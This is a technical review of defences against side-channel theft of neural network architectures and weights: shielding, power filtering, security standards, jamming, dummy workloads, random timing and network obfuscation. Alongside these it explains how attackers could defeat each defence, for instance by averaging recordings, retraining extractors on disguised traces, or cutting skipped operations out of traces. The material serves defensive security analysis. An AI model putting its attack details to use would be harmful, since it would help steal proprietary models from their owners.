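MagWhisper is a covert channel, which means that a program inside the computer deliberately sends data. An attacker stealing an architecture instead has to interpret whatever the network happens to emit. Malware can choose a slow, regular signal, repeat it and add error correction. Even so, at its top speed of about 133 bits a second, MagWhisper could send only about 16 bits in the time of one ModelSpy recording. The cage experiment shows that the magnetic field escapes, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could read a network's layers from that field.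 Malware that could already read the model's files would be a bigger problem for the owner than the escaping field, which it could use to send a 500-byte description of the architecture in half a minute.

The most relevant evidence on theft is the magnetic attack by Maia and colleagues, which needed a sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable. The field of a single wire is 70 times weaker at 35 cm than at 5 mm, a loss of about 37 decibels. A real cable's field fades faster because the current returns through a neighbouring wire. A large cabinet therefore gives some protection against magnetic attacks by keeping the sensor away from the cable, even if its walls do not block the field.

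### Filtering the power supply

The power cable carries a signal out of the room even when no radio waves escape. A low-pass filter lets the 50 or 60 Hz mains current through and blocks much higher frequencies. But a filter that cut off too close to the mains frequency would waste power, so commercial filters built for emission security typically pass signals in the kilohertz range, according to MIRI.

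Neural networks move from layer to layer at about that pace. ModelSpy needs a gigahertz carrier to receive the pattern through the air, but in a power cable the pattern can appear directly as a slow rise and fall in current. The computer's own power supply smooths out some of this variation but not all of it, since Guri and colleagues sent 1,000 bits a second through a power line by varying a processor's workload. MIRI assesses filters against this kind of deliberate transmission but does not report a test against architecture extraction.

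Designers of cryptographic chips have also tried to smooth the current before it leaves the chip, a technique called signature attenuation. A circuit between the power supply and the encryption hardware draws a nearly constant current, while a small store of charge on the chip covers brief surges in demand. An attacker measuring the supply current sees an almost flat line and needs many more traces to find the key.

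This is much harder on a GPU. Encryption hardware is small and its revealing surges last nanoseconds, while a network layer can change a whole GPU's power draw for milliseconds. Hiding a 100-watt rise that lasts one millisecond takes 0.1 joules of stored energy. Supplying that at one volt, with a permitted dip of 5 per cent, requires a capacitor of about two farads, far more than fits on a chip. The GPU could instead draw its maximum power constantly and turn the surplus into heat, but that would be expensive. Microcontrollers running small networks are better candidates because they are more like encryption chips. Success on encryption circuits does not establish that the technique would hide a network's layers on a GPU or a microcontroller.

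### What security standards ask for

Governments have worried about stray emissions for decades. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside it. TEMPEST, originally an NSA code name, is now the usual term for protection against such leaks. NATO's SDIP-27 standard has three levels, for attackers who can get within about one metre, 20 metres or 100 metres of the equipment. Equipment that meets only the 20-metre level might still be readable from six metres away.

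*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI companies. It is a draft standard for protecting the most capable models from the top-priority operations of the world's strongest intelligence services. It calls for buildings that follow ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with radio shielding and power conditioning where applicable. Systems that process the protected models would also sit in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. How much of ICD 705 applies depends partly on whether the company wants to protect only its weights and cryptographic keys or its algorithms too.

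The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of protection for the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. Radio shielding first appears at level 4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Level 5 adds isolated facilities with shielding against emissions. Among the experts consulted for the report, some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that such measures were necessary or cost-effective, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states.

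ModelSpy suggests that RAND's framework introduces shielding at too high a level. Level 3 covers disgruntled employees and industrial spies, but the only physical measure it adds is to prevent surveillance through windows. An employee could carry ModelSpy's equipment to work in a backpack, and would not have to build an extractor from scratch because Xiao and colleagues have published their code and data. But an employee can often learn an architecture more easily by talking to colleagues or reading documents, so shielding at level 3 makes most sense for a company that has already restricted who knows the design.

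### What shielding costs

MIRI estimates that the steel for an enclosure with 68 square metres of panels would cost $310 to $445 before fabrication. Its full set of defences for a group of eight racks would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks at $4 million each. MIRI expects power filters to account for much of this, possibly along with jamming and monitoring equipment. The estimate is provisional, excludes guards and inspections, and assumes mass production, although manufacturers now make most of these filters to order.

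That price is for an enclosure with less than 100 decibels of shielding. MIRI chose a simpler design because high-power cables, optical links and cooling air would make the NSA specification hard to meet around AI racks. It also designed the system to help inspectors enforce an international agreement on AI, and for that purpose a leak of a few thousand bits a second is tolerable. At 5,000 bits a second, sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years. A 500-byte description of an architecture would take less than a second, so a company that wants to keep its architecture secret needs a much stricter limit than one worried only about its weights.

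MIRI believes that operators could retrofit its defences to existing data centres. But Thiergart and colleagues assume a stronger attacker and want tighter protection. They argue that companies must plan secure buildings years ahead because they cannot add them at short notice.

### Data centres and devices in the open

A guarded data centre can use distance as well as shielding. If a fence keeps outsiders 60 metres from the racks, the signal that reaches them is 20 decibels weaker than at six metres, even without shielding. Walls and neighbouring equipment may weaken it further. The operator can then concentrate on the people allowed inside. Xiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who poses as maintenance staff and walks down a corridor next to the victim's office. The draft SL5 standard guards against such visitors with controlled entrances. It also requires anyone with unescorted access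 to the protected areas to hold its highest clearance and work in pairs.

The owner of a camera, drone or car has much less control. Mohammadi and colleagues note that attackers can often get close to such devices, which have little protection against tampering, partly because manufacturers need to keep them cheap. Some researchers have proposed running neural networks in roadside units such as lamp posts. An attacker could park near one for hours with an antenna too large to carry unnoticed through an office.

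A manufacturer can solder a small metal cover over the processor and memory, as phone makers do, and leave the device's radio antennas outside it. This is inexpensive and could stop someone on the pavement from picking up the chips' emissions. But an attacker who buys the same device can open it at home, remove the cover and place a probe directly on the chip. Tamper sensors that erase the model when someone opens the case make this harder, although the attacker can buy another unit and try again.

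## Adding noise: jamming, dummy work and random timing

An owner who cannot keep the signal inside a device can try to mask it with noise. The noise can come from a radio transmitter beside the computer, extra work on the same chip, or random changes to the timing of the network's operations.

Noise is easy to add to machines already in service. A transmitter or background program works the same way whatever network the chip is running, so a cloud provider could protect customers' networks without knowing their design. Extra work on the chip also disturbs several side channels at once, because power draw, magnetic field and radio emissions all vary with the total workload. Near the limit of an attacker's range, even a little noise can matter. Doubling the noise power lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by 3 decibels, as much as moving from five to seven metres away, which halved ModelSpy's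 segmentation accuracy.

A trained network usually runs the same layers in the same order every time, so an attacker can remove most random noise by recording repeated runs and averaging them.

### How averaging removes noise

Suppose an attacker records N inferences of the same network and lines them up. Recording number i is the sum of a layer pattern s, which is always the same, and noise n, which is different each time:

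xᵢ(t) = s(t) + nᵢ(t)

Averaging the recordings leaves s unchanged, while the noise partly cancels. If each recording has independent noise of power σ², the N noises add up to a power of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its power by N², which leaves σ²/N. The result is

SNR after averaging = N × SNR of one recording

or a gain of 10 × log₁₀(N) decibels. The table applies this to a network that runs 100 times a second.

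| Recording time | Inferences | Gain in SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 | 20 dB |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | 38 dB |
| 1 hour | 360,000 | 56 dB |

Making the noise 1,000 times more powerful lowers the SNR by 30 decibels, but an attacker can recover that loss in ten seconds by averaging repeated recordings. Larger networks take longer to run, so the attacker gets fewer recordings in the same time. At about 0.1 seconds per inference, ResNet-101 would yield about 600 recordings a minute, and averaging them would raise the SNR by 28 decibels.

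The attacker gains this much only if the recordings line up. When the alignment errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, averaging multiplies the amplitude of a pattern at frequency f by

e^(−2π²f²τ²)

If busy and quiet layers alternate every millisecond, the pattern repeats at 500 Hz. Averaging recordings with alignment errors of 0.1 milliseconds keeps 95 per cent of the pattern's amplitude, but errors of one millisecond leave less than 1 per cent. Under heavy noise, a single recording may have no feature clear enough to align it by. If inferences run at a steady pace, the attacker can instead cut one long recording into segments at the repeat interval.

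Averaging also works poorly if the noise is similar from one inference to the next. If the noise in any two recordings has a correlation of ρ, the noise power left after averaging is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

This never falls below ρσ², however many recordings the attacker makes. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging can never gain more than 10 decibels.

Some attackers will have too few recordings to average out the noise. A doorbell camera that runs its network once a minute gives an attacker only 60 recordings an hour, and averaging them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 18 decibels. But ModelSpy can work from one clean recording, so a shortage of recordings protects the network only if the noise is strong enough to spoil a recording of a single inference.

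A similar trade-off applies to batch size. Maia and colleagues suggest processing very small batches, even single images, so that each operation ends before the signal settles. This weakens each recording, but an owner who replaces one batch of 64 images with 64 separate inferences gives the attacker 64 times as many recordings, which could improve the attacker's signal-to-noise ratio by up to 18 decibels.

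### Noise in a single recording

An attacker may not need to average out the noise, because an extractor can use the surrounding layers to correct a noisy reading. Hu and colleagues tested DeepSniffer's tolerance by adding random errors to the volumes of data that each kernel reads and writes. Errors of 5 per cent left the layer error rate (LER) at about 0.08, the same as without noise. Errors of 10 per cent raised it to 0.09, and 30 per cent raised it to 0.16, or about one correction for every six layers.

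In *NeuroUnlock*, a study of attacks on disguised networks, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) cite this result as evidence that noise is an inefficient defence. They argue that the LER should be close to or above 1 to prevent theft safely. That target is demanding, since an empty guess scores exactly 1, but an LER of 0.16 would fall short of even a much lower target.

The DeepSniffer test was mild, however. Noise with 30 per cent of the signal's amplitude corresponds to an SNR of about 10 decibels, so the signal was still much stronger than the noise. Hu and colleagues also added the errors to profiler data instead of running dummy memory accesses on a real machine, and apparently left each kernel's run time unchanged. Their result is good evidence that light noise in the memory channel does not stop an extractor, but we can infer little from it about heavy noise in a physical trace.

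### Radio jamming

A jammer transmits random noise in the band where the GPU leaks. Its position matters as well as its power. If both signals spread freely, the attacker receives them in the ratio

signal ÷ jamming = (GPU power ÷ jammer power) × (distance to jammer ÷ distance to GPU)²

When the jammer is right beside the GPU, an attacker is almost equally far from both, so the ratio of the GPU's signal to the jamming is about the same at one metre as at six. This gives jamming an advantage over weak shielding, because an attacker can overcome weak shielding by moving closer. The advantage shrinks if the jammer is elsewhere in the room. If the jammer is three metres from the GPU, an attacker standing one metre from the GPU on the far side is four metres from the jammer, which improves the ratio by 12 decibels. The attacker could also point a directional antenna away from the jammer, or record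 the jamming with a second antenna and subtract it.

Xiao and colleagues measured how radio interference affects ModelSpy. A nearby device downloaded data through an ordinary Wi-Fi router at about 240 megabits a second while ModelSpy recorded the GPU.

| Router's distance from the computer | Readings labelled correctly | Sizes correct |
|---|---|---|
| No router | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 2 metres | 96.6% | 85.5% |
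| 1 metre | 88.4% | 80.7% |

At one metre, the router reduced the attacker's accuracy about as much as moving the antenna back to five metres did. At two metres, it barely affected accuracy on layer types, but it still caused more than a third of the loss in size accuracy seen at one metre.

A purpose-built jammer would probably work better than the router. The router's channel was centred on 5.18 GHz, while ModelSpy recorded a band only 8 MHz wide around 5 GHz, which Xiao and colleagues had chosen to avoid Wi-Fi. Noise at 5 GHz would do more harm for the same power. Wi-Fi traffic also comes in bursts, and ModelSpy's cleaning step removes brief spikes but would not remove steady noise. However, the extractor had not been trained on recordings made with the router on. An attacker who expected interference could train on such recordings and might recover some of the lost accuracy.

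An attacker could also tune to another frequency, because the leak spans at least 5 to 6 GHz. A jammer that spread its power evenly over that range would put only 1/125 of it into any 8 MHz band, a loss of 21 decibels. It would also interfere with Wi-Fi, which uses much of the same range. Xiao and colleagues propose jamming as a countermeasure but acknowledge this drawback.

Jamming may also be illegal. US federal law prohibits companies and private individuals from operating radio jammers, even on their own premises, and many other countries have similar bans. A noise source as weak as the GPU's own emissions might fall within the ordinary limits for electronic equipment, but regulators often apply different rules to deliberate transmitters. Putting the jammer in a shielded enclosure would reduce interference with other people's equipment, but an owner with a good enclosure has much less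 need for a jammer.

Radio jamming also does nothing against a magnetic sensor on the power cable or a probe on the power supply. Designers of encryption chips protect the supply with circuits that draw random amounts of current. A GPU's power swings are too large for such circuits to be practical, as they are for signature attenuation, but the GPU can produce a similar disturbance by running extra work.

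### Dummy work on the same chip

Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy inferences on the GPU alongside the real one. They did not test this against ModelSpy. As evidence that it works, they cite earlier research on a different task, detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining from a GPU's magnetic field.

Maia and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their magnetic attack, although their background jobs were not neural networks. They first ran a GPU stress test while the network processed a large batch, which kept the chip constantly busy and completely distorted the signal. They then trained an extractor on clean recordings from a GTX 1080 and tested it under a gradually increasing background load. Light, variable GPU use, such as an ordinary desktop produces, made no real difference. Accuracy fell once the background job used about 35 per cent of the GPU, and at 45 to 50 per cent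 the job masked the network. The network itself used between 10 and 45 per cent, so the dummy work had to be about as heavy as the real work.

Maia and colleagues stopped adding load when accuracy fell below 50 per cent. Accuracy at that level may be no better than labelling every reading a convolution, since convolutions made up about half the readings in their main test on the GTX 1080. But their attacker had not trained on noisy recordings. An adaptive attacker could run the same background program on an identical card and train on the mixed signals, and would probably then tolerate a heavier load.

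Dummy networks are harder to average away than random noise because they produce steps like those of real layers. If the same dummy network starts with every real inference, its noise is nearly the same in each measurement (a correlation close to 1), and the average shows both networks added together. If different dummy networks start at random moments, they average out to a flat background, but only after the attacker has lined up the real inferences, which is difficult when the dummy layers have the same sharp edges as the real ones. The networks also compete for memory and processors, so a real layer takes longer when it overlaps with heavy dummy work, and the pattern stretches differently each time.

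An attacker who obtains a fixed dummy network can train an extractor to separate it from the real one. If the manufacturer gives each device a different dummy, the attacker can average across several devices that share the same real network. Random dummies avoid both problems but lack the high correlation that prevents averaging from removing a fixed dummy.

Dummy work causes more delay when the GPU is already busy. A half-idle GPU can run some dummy work with little delay. On a fully loaded GPU, dummy work that takes half the chip's time roughly doubles the time per inference, and the owner would need a second GPU to maintain throughput. Xiao and colleagues warn that the slowdown could cost AI companies money. Maia and colleagues add that constant heavy use may shorten a GPU's life.

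Energy is a smaller expense for a workstation. A background job that adds 150 watts around the clock uses about 1,300 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $200 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same job would quickly drain the battery of a drone or portable camera. A cloud provider can sometimes avoid this waste by running other customers' work as the noise, but the protection depends on how much work those customers have.

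### Shuffling and random delays

Researchers have designed several other randomized defenses to protect weights. To recover a weight, an attacker has to compare the same operation across many traces, so randomly changing when that operation runs makes the attack harder.

Batina and colleagues propose shuffling, a standard protection for encryption. Multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, so the device can do them in a new random order at every inference. With N operations in random order, each one occurs at a given moment in only about one run in N. This cuts the correlation the attacker looks for about N-fold and multiplies the number of traces needed by about N². An attacker who adds up the signal over all N positions can reduce that increase to about N-fold. The device also needs a good source of random numbers, which Batina and colleagues say typically takes up a lot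 of chip area and slows the device considerably.

Shuffling leaves the architecture exposed. Each layer still needs the previous layer's output, so the layers run in the same order. A shuffled layer also performs the same number of multiplications and takes about as long. The defender can reorder whole layers only if the network has parallel branches.

Shuffling also doesn't hide the run time that reveals a layer's activation function. In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) tried to hide it by adding a random delay to every computation of the function. They measured three functions on a 32-bit ARM microcontroller, using 2,000 random inputs for each.

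| Activation function | Average time without delay | Average time with delay |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 ms | 6.31 ms |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 ms | 6.72 ms |
| Tanh | 0.52 ms | 6.81 ms |

With the delay, individual times ranged from about 3 to 10 milliseconds for all three functions, so an attacker can no longer identify the function from a single measurement. But ReLU is still 0.41 milliseconds faster than sigmoid on average, almost the same gap as before, because the delay adds about the same amount to both. If the delays have a standard deviation of 2 to 3 milliseconds, roughly 1,000 to 2,200 timings of each function would be enough to tell the two apart clearly. A layer with 4,096 neurons computes its activation function 4,096 times per inference, so an attacker who could time each computation separately might need only one inference.

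Breier and colleagues also compared the timing of 5,000 inferences on a fixed input with 5,000 on random inputs, and found no significant difference once they had added the delay. This indicates that timing no longer reveals the input, but it doesn't establish that the function is also hidden, which is what matters to an attacker trying to steal the architecture.

The delay added between 2.8 and 11 per cent to the computation time of a neuron with 4,096 inputs, the size used in the last layers of VGG-19. The percentage is small because such a neuron spends about 90 milliseconds on arithmetic. At the same speed, a neuron with 100 inputs spends about 2.3 milliseconds on arithmetic, and the delay would more than triple its run time.

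Small random delays also do little to hide a layer's size, because they average out within the layer. The total of n independent delays grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only with the square root of n. Across 4,096 neurons, delays of about 6 milliseconds add up to around 25 seconds and vary in total by less than 1 per cent from run to run. An attacker who knows the average delay can subtract it and still estimate the number of neurons.

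### Random skipping and Double Strike

*MACPruning* (Ding et al., 2025) proposes randomly skipping some multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), in which a chip multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. The method marks in advance the pixels of an image that have little effect on the network's answer. In the first layer, it skips the operation for each of these pixels with a fixed probability, such as one half. It processes every important pixel, always in the same order.

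Skipping operations interferes with weight theft in two ways. The timing of each operation depends on how many earlier ones the device has skipped. The running total also depends on which pixels it has skipped, so an attacker who doesn't know those choices cannot predict the total. In theory, the number of traces needed to recover the weights grows exponentially.

*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) found that skipping pixels leaves a pattern. Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version for an ARM microcontroller. The program first checks whether a pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. Important pixels, processed unimportant pixels and skipped pixels therefore each leave a section of trace with a distinctive length and shape.

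The attacker slides these three shapes along each trace to label every operation. The important pixels never change, so a trace whose labels put them in different places from the majority probably contains mistakes, and the attacker discards it. The attacker then sets the skipped pixels to zero in the recorded inputs, extracts the pieces of trace for the important pixels, and joins them. The resulting traces line up again, so a standard attack works on them.

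Casalino and colleagues targeted 25 important weights in a small network, using 50,000 traces. The attack recovered three of them (12 per cent) without the cutting and joining and 24 (96 per cent) with it, close to the 97 per cent success rate on an unprotected network. It also recovered all ten of the unimportant weights it targeted, because this chip leaks information about a weight while processing the next one.

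Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the program's branches would not solve the problem, because the method would still skip some operations and never skip others. But their experiment used one small network on a slow chip that runs operations one after another, and the attacker knew the program in detail. The result is strong evidence against protecting weights this way on microcontrollers, but much weaker evidence about random work on a GPU, where thousands of operations overlap and an attacker may be unable to isolate the dummy ones.

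MACPruning is unlikely to protect an architecture. It is designed for an attacker who already knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. The skipping also affects only the first layer, and that layer's running time barely varies between runs. Suppose a neuron has 3,072 inputs and half of them are unimportant. With a skipping probability of one half, it processes 2,304 inputs on average, and this number rarely changes by more than 2 per cent between runs.

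### Combining noise with random timing

A defender could disrupt a GPU's layer sequence by adding random pauses between whole layers, but pauses alone are weak protection. The GPU's activity drops during a pause, so an attacker with a clean recording can cut out the quiet periods and join the layers together, much as Casalino and colleagues did with single operations.

Noise and pauses could work better together, however. Strong noise hides where the pauses are, and the pauses prevent the attacker from averaging the noise away. The attacker then has to estimate the layer pattern and the timing of every recording at the same time, which takes far more data. When recordings line up, lowering the SNR by 10 decibels multiplies the number of recordings needed by ten. In a simplified version of the harder problem, where each recording has one unknown random shift and noise dominates the signal,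 the number needed grows as 1/SNR³, so the same reduction multiplies it by 1,000.

Combining noise with random pauses is probably the best way to use noise against a patient attacker, but neither Xiao and colleagues nor Maia and colleagues tested it. A real attacker might do better than in the simplified calculation, because an extractor already knows what common layers look like and which tend to follow each other. Pauses totalling a fifth of the original run time also make every inference that much longer, in addition to the overhead of the noise. Filling the pauses with dummy layers would make them harder to find and make the network look like a different one.

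## Changing the execution so that it shows a different network

An attacker can remove random noise by averaging many recordings, but averaging does not help against a good disguise. A disguised network computes the same outputs as the original through different operations, which it repeats in every run. More recordings therefore only give the attacker a clearer view of the decoy architecture, the false network an attacker would infer from the trace.

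Li and colleagues argued for this approach in 2021, when they published NeurObfuscator, a tool for disguising networks on GPUs. Hardware changes such as oblivious RAM or redesigned memory circuits can hide a network's memory traffic, but they slow the chip down and don't protect devices that customers already own. A manufacturer can send a software disguise to those devices in an update. The disguise changes the work the chip does, so it alters run time, power draw and memory traffic together, and the owner can choose how much speed to give up for it.

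*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed two ways to disguise a network from an attacker who monitors the cache. One adds extra layers at random places. The other rewrites the skip connections of a ResNet as separate paths that can be computed independently. Rewriting the first three blocks of ResNet-50 this way raised the attack's errors from two or three to 28, though the paper calls the effect marginal.

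NeurObfuscator offers eight function-preserving changes, which alter how the network is built or run but leave its outputs the same. Li and colleagues borrowed several of them from research on automatic network design, where engineers use them to enlarge a trained network without losing what it has learned.

### Splitting a layer in two

The second convolution in the four-layer example network turns 64 channels into 128, using filters three pixels square. It has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. A change called layer branching can divide its 128 filters into two groups of 64, with 36,864 weights each, and run the groups as separate convolutions. No filter uses another filter's result, so joining the two sets of channels gives the original output:

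W ∗ X = join(W₁ ∗ X, W₂ ∗ X)

Here X is the layer's input, W is its weights and ∗ stands for convolution.

Branching can also divide the input. Each filter adds up contributions from all 64 input channels, so two convolutions can handle 32 channels each, and an addition then combines their results:

W ∗ X = W₁ ∗ X₁ + W₂ ∗ X₂

The table shows the work involved for an input of 16 by 16, on the same assumptions as before.

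| Operation | Multiplications | Numbers read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolution | 18,874,368 | 90,112 | 32,768 |
| Split by output: each half | 9,437,184 | 53,248 | 16,384 |
| Split by output: the join | 0 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Split by input: each half | 9,437,184 | 45,056 | 32,768 |
| Split by input: the addition | 0 | 65,536 | 32,768 |

The total number of multiplications stays the same, but the trace now contains three operations instead of one. In the output split, each half writes 16,384 numbers, so an attacker would infer two convolutions with 64 output channels each. The input split looks like two convolutions that each turn 32 channels into 128.

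The network still runs more slowly, because the GPU has to start more kernels, read some data twice and combine the results. Li and colleagues timed the output split on single convolutions of several sizes and found that it added 21 to 27 per cent to the layer's run time. Splitting a layer four ways added 38 to 49 per cent.

### Adding layers that change nothing

Layer deepening inserts an extra layer that copies its input. For a convolution, each filter needs a single weight of one, at its centre and on its own channel, and zeros everywhere else:

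U[a, b, d, m] = 1 if a = (k₁ − 1)/2, b = (k₂ − 1)/2 and d = m
U[a, b, d, m] = 0 otherwise

The letters a and b give the position within a k₁ by k₂ pixel filter, counting from zero. The input channel is d and the output channel is m. The formula in the NeurObfuscator paper has the ones and zeros swapped, which would scramble the output. Li and colleagues prefer 1×1 filters because they need the least arithmetic. With 128 channels, such a layer has 16,384 weights, all but 128 of which are zero.

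The copied numbers pass through the activation function a second time. A second pass through ReLU changes nothing, because the first pass has already replaced the negative numbers with zero and ReLU leaves all other numbers unchanged. The copying would not work with a sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5 and then 0.5 into about 0.62. Applying batch normalisation a second time also changes the numbers, so the extra layer has to come before batch normalisation.

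Layer skipping adds a convolution whose weights are all zero. The network runs it on a layer's output X and adds the result to X:

0 ∗ X + X = X

Deepening added 39 to 89 per cent to the run time of the layer it followed, and skipping added 70 to 130 per cent. A GPU normally multiplies by zero just as it multiplies by any other number, so the added layers take as long and move as much data as real ones. But circuits draw less current when their inputs stay at zero, so a layer full of zeros could stand out in a power or electromagnetic trace. Li and colleagues used extractors that measured only run time, memory traffic and cache activity, so their tests could not have detected this difference.

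### Changing the apparent size of a layer

Layer widening gives a convolution more output channels by copying some of its filters. Widening 64 filters by a quarter adds copies of 16 of them, making 80. The next layer receives those 16 channels twice, so widening also halves that layer's weights for both copies to keep its output unchanged. If a channel has the value 6 and its weight is 0.4, it contributes 2.4. With the weight halved to 0.2, the two copies contribute 1.2 each, which also adds up to 2.4.

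Kernel widening puts a ring of zeros around each filter. A 3×3 filter becomes 5×5, and the image gets a wider border of zeros so that the output keeps its size. The extra weights don't change the result, but the layer does about 2.8 times as many multiplications (25/9).

Dummy addition adds a grid of zeros to a layer's output. The compiler, which translates the network into instructions for the chip, usually merges the addition into that layer. The layer then reads more data than it needs, so an attacker who estimates the layer's size from memory traffic gets the wrong answer.

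Li and colleagues tried all three on the first two convolutions of VGG-19 and measured how badly an extractor misjudged the second convolution, which also has 64 input and 128 output channels. Widening the first convolution by a quarter gave a dimension error rate (DER) of 1.20 and increased run time by 4 per cent. Kernel widening was usually too slow, except on the first convolution, which reads only three channels and so does relatively little arithmetic. Enlarging that convolution's filters gave a DER of 0.88 and increased run time by 5 per cent. Dummy addition had no effect on the second convolution, because the GPU computed that convolution in several kernels and the compiler did not merge the addition into the first of them. On an ordinary single-kernel convolution, dummy addition gave a DER of 0.42 and increased run time by 4 per cent.

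### Rearranging the work in the compiler

The last two changes alter how the compiler runs the network's layers without changing the layers themselves. A compiler normally merges a convolution with the normalisation and ReLU that follow, so the GPU doesn't have to write out the intermediate results and read them back. Selective fusion prevents some of these merges. The GPU still performs the same steps in the same order, but two more kernels appear in the trace, and the layer takes 14 to 15 per cent longer.

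Schedule modification changes how a kernel divides its work. The compiler cuts a large calculation into blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memories, and the plan for doing so is called a schedule. For one convolution, the automatic tuner in TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, divided a dimension of 128 into 4 × 8 × 4. NeurObfuscator can change that to 1 × 8 × 16. The GPU still does every multiplication once, but it fetches the data in a different pattern.

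Changing the schedules was the most effective way to disguise a layer's size. Among 100 random changes, a few gave a DER above 1 while adding about 1 per cent to run time. Other schedules can add much more overhead, and one that Li and colleagues tried sharply increased run time and memory reads.

Some of these changes make the computer add the same numbers in a different order, so rounding may change the last digits of an output. This will rarely change the network's answer, but a manufacturer of safety-critical equipment might have to retest the disguised network before selling it.

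### Searching for a disguise on a time budget

Using every change on every layer would make a network far too slow, and even a small network has too many combinations to try them all. NeurObfuscator looks for a good one with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with 16 random combinations, runs each disguised network on the GPU, and gives it a score:

score = average LER ÷ (ε + ((T − (1 + B) × T₀) ÷ T₀)²)

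LER is the layer error rate, averaged over a set of extractors. T₀ is the original run time, T is the disguised run time, and B is the slowdown the owner will accept, such as 0.02 for 2 per cent. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A network scores lower if it runs faster or slower than its target run time, so the search tends to use the whole budget.

The algorithm pairs combinations from the better-scoring half, swaps parts of them, and makes random alterations that become smaller as the search continues. It then discards the worse half and repeats the process. The scores settled after about 20 rounds. Layer branching and selective fusion contributed most to disguising the sequence of layers because they added the least overhead, but combining all four sequence changes worked better than using any one alone.

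A search with a budget of 2 per cent produced the disguised ResNet-18 with an LER of 2.44 (44 edits for 18 layers). A separate search, which used DER instead of LER, disguised the size of the VGG-19 convolution.

| Extra run time allowed | Channels extracted (input, output) | DER |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64, 128 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 177, 91 | 2.05 |
| 2% | 207, 93 | 2.51 |
| 5% | 225, 92 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 176, 319 | 3.24 |
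| 20% | 141, 413 | 3.43 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 1 per cent, because the search uses the cheapest changes first.

### Why the extractors failed

The ResNet-18 result looks too good for a slowdown limited to 2 per cent. If all 18 layers took equally long, each would account for 5.6 per cent of the run time, and splitting one of them in two would make the whole network 1.2 to 1.5 per cent slower. The limit would therefore allow one split, or a few more on short layers, so the disguised network is unlikely to contain anything like 44 extra layers.

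Most of the 44 edits are probably extractor errors caused by an unfamiliar trace. The extractors were trained only on undisguised networks, in which the compiler had merged each ReLU into the layer before it. Their training data had no examples of ReLU in its own kernel, so when selective fusion produced one, they may well have labelled it as another kind of layer.

An attacker who knows about NeurObfuscator can download it, disguise thousands of networks and train on the results. Extra layers that really run would still mislead this attacker, at least until the attacker learned to recognize them. But errors that came only from unfamiliar traces could disappear quickly. Ahmadi and colleagues developed such an attack, NeuroUnlock, a year after NeurObfuscator.

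The result also covers only one kind of attacker. For networks that process large images, Li and colleagues tested the disguise against three extractors that used run time, memory traffic and cache counters. They left out extractors with less information, which already performed poorly on the undisguised networks. The 2.44 figure therefore applies to an attacker with unusually detailed measurements, and does not establish how the disguise would affect someone who can observe only run time or electromagnetic emissions.

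Li and colleagues did not check how well an attacker's surrogate would perform with the decoy architecture, leaving this to future work. This matters because a decoy can itself be a good network, a problem *ObfuNAS* (2022) tried to address.

### What an antenna might pick up

All of these traces came from a profiler and contained no noise. Li and colleagues wanted to test the strongest possible attacker, and clean data does help an attacker read an undisguised network. But a disguise that confuses an attacker with clean traces may fail when the traces are noisy.

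ModelSpy labels one reading every 0.1 milliseconds. Suppose a convolution lasts two milliseconds and the defender splits it by output. The GPU would run two convolutions of about one millisecond each, probably only a few microseconds apart. ModelSpy could still label all of their readings "convolution", so it might report a single layer of about the original length, followed by a brief join. The split would then slow the network without adding a convolution to the attacker's list.

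Changes that last longer should be easier to detect from a distance. A false convolution that runs between two real ones of different sizes would add its own step to the signal, but it is one of the changes with the most overhead. NeurObfuscator can change cache use with little overhead, but an antenna may not pick up those differences at all.

Xiao and colleagues did not test ModelSpy against a defense that disguises the network's architecture. In their closest experiment, switching the victim from PyTorch to TensorFlow greatly reduced ModelSpy's accuracy, but training ModelSpy on both frameworks restored nearly all of it. If an attacker can learn the effects of a compiler-level disguise as easily, the disguise will protect the architecture only until the attacker obtains examples of disguised executions to train on.

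### Scheduling against an electromagnetic probe

In *NNReArch*, Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022) designed a way to disguise electromagnetic traces and measured traces from real hardware. They set up an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, as a simple neural network accelerator. They sampled its emissions a billion times a second with a near-field probe and averaged 50 runs to reduce noise.

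At this level of detail, a convolution appears as a regular series of bursts and pauses. N bursts of activity, each lasting w, are followed by a pause of length S, and the whole pattern repeats M times:

duration = M × (N × w + S)

The accelerator processes 16 input channels at once, so a convolution with 256 input channels normally produces 16 bursts in each group. If the schedule divides the channels into two blocks, each group has only eight. An attacker who counts eight bursts cannot tell from that number alone whether the layer has 128 input channels in one block or 256 in two.

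NNReArch uses this ambiguity in two ways. The first, its balance mode, gives identical layers different schedules. TVM's tuner gave the four identical convolutions near the end of VGG-19 the same schedule, so an attacker who worked out one could immediately recognise the other three. NNReArch gave each a different schedule, which increased the time to run all the convolutions in VGG-19 by 3.06 per cent, from 1,670 to 1,721 milliseconds.

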